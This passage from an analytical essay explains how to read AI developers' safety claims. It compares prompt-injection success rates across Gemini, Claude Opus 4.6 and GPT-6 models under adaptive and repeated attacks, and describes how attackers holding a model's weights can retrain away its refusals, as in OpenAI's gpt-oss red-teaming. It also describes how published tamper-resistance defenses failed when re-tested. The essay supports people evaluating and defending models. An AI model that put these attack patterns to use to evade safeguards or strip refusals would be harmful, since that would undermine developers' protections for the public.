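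Testing only the finished product would have revealed no problems, even though a single layer provided all the protection, and tests of the bare model alone would have shown a danger that the product's users didn't face. The same caution applies to tests of what models can do. When the institute measured the hacking ability of the new OpenAI models, it turned off their cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

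A claim may also cover only some customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for Mythos. A jailbreak test on Fable therefore doesn't cover an attacker who lies on the application or takes over an approved organization's account. Stopping that attacker depends more on Anthropic's vetting than on the classifiers.

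### Prompt injection results in system cards

The three companies report prompt injection in ways that make their figures almost impossible to compare:

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Product safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, calendar (2025) | Adaptive | One message, prepared with 2,160 queries | Off | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen (February 2026) | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
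| Same | Adaptive | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Same | Adaptive | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test (September 2026) | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan test (September 2026) | Fixed list | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The Gemini and Astra figures in this table differ by a factor of 450, but they are not directly comparable as measures of vulnerability. The Gemini figure is for a much older model and the most successful of three attacks, while Astra's 0.21% is an average over many attempts.

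The Claude figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, are the most informative because they show how the success rate changes as the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist repeated attempts. The product's safeguards lowered that rate, but it was still above 50%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

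OpenAI published two test results for Astra that suggest different amounts of progress. In the company's own test, the failure rate per query fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 0.21%. The other test came from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, and used 1,810 attacks selected from contests earlier that year. In that test, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

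The number of attempts doesn't explain this difference. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, only a 3.5-fold improvement. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red in its own test. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside, but they were a fixed list. Neither figure can replace a test by an outside attacker who adapts.

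Anthropic has also used a Gray Swan benchmark. Its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports what Anthropic says was the best result on the benchmark up to then. Gray Swan's contests keep producing new attacks, so results on different editions may not be comparable. Other parts of Anthropic's testing would be harder to prepare a model for. The table of contents of one of its cards lists separate sections for tests with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for attacks that work.

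A robustness figure for a company's best model may not apply to the model most people use. In October 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives robustness to indirect injections as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If OpenAI used the same test as for Astra, Luna failed 20 times as often as Astra and slightly more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

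### When the attacker has the weights

Most of the protections in these tests disappear when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model or run it on their own computers without classifiers, query limits or the risk of having their account closed. A company can patch a hosted model after someone finds a jailbreak, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

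Counting refusals is therefore of little use for judging the risk of an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed that an attacker would succeed in removing the model's refusals, and asked how dangerous it could become. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own expertise and training methods to retrain gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

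The retrained model did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own services. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level of danger at which it requires stronger safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss was at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

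This attacker is much stronger than the one in most system cards, since few outsiders could match OpenAI's skill at training models. Its failure to produce a dangerous model is therefore good evidence of safety. The conclusion still depends on the two fields OpenAI chose, its definition of "High", and a comparison with other models that were public in August 2025. A release that adds little danger to what is already available may still add to a level that is too high.

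The result can also become outdated. The weights stay the same while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so an attacker in 2027 may be able to train gpt-oss to be more capable than OpenAI could in 2025. OpenAI can't change the released weights in response, as it could with a hosted model.

Other researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful retraining. Such a defense would allow a company to publish weights without assuming that attackers can remove the safeguards. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, re-tested two such defenses. The original papers had reported that the safeguards survived retraining. Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the original test conditions could make the safeguards fail. They warned that even careful researchers can easily overestimate how durable such defenses are.

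The original tests in effect assumed that an attacker would retrain the model in a few particular ways. Someone who has the weights can also retrain it in other ways, and can keep trying without the company seeing the failures. A developer who relies on such a defense would need to test it against far more kinds of retraining than the two papers did. Until a defense has passed those tests, it is safer to decide whether to publish a model by assuming, as OpenAI does, that its refusals will fail.
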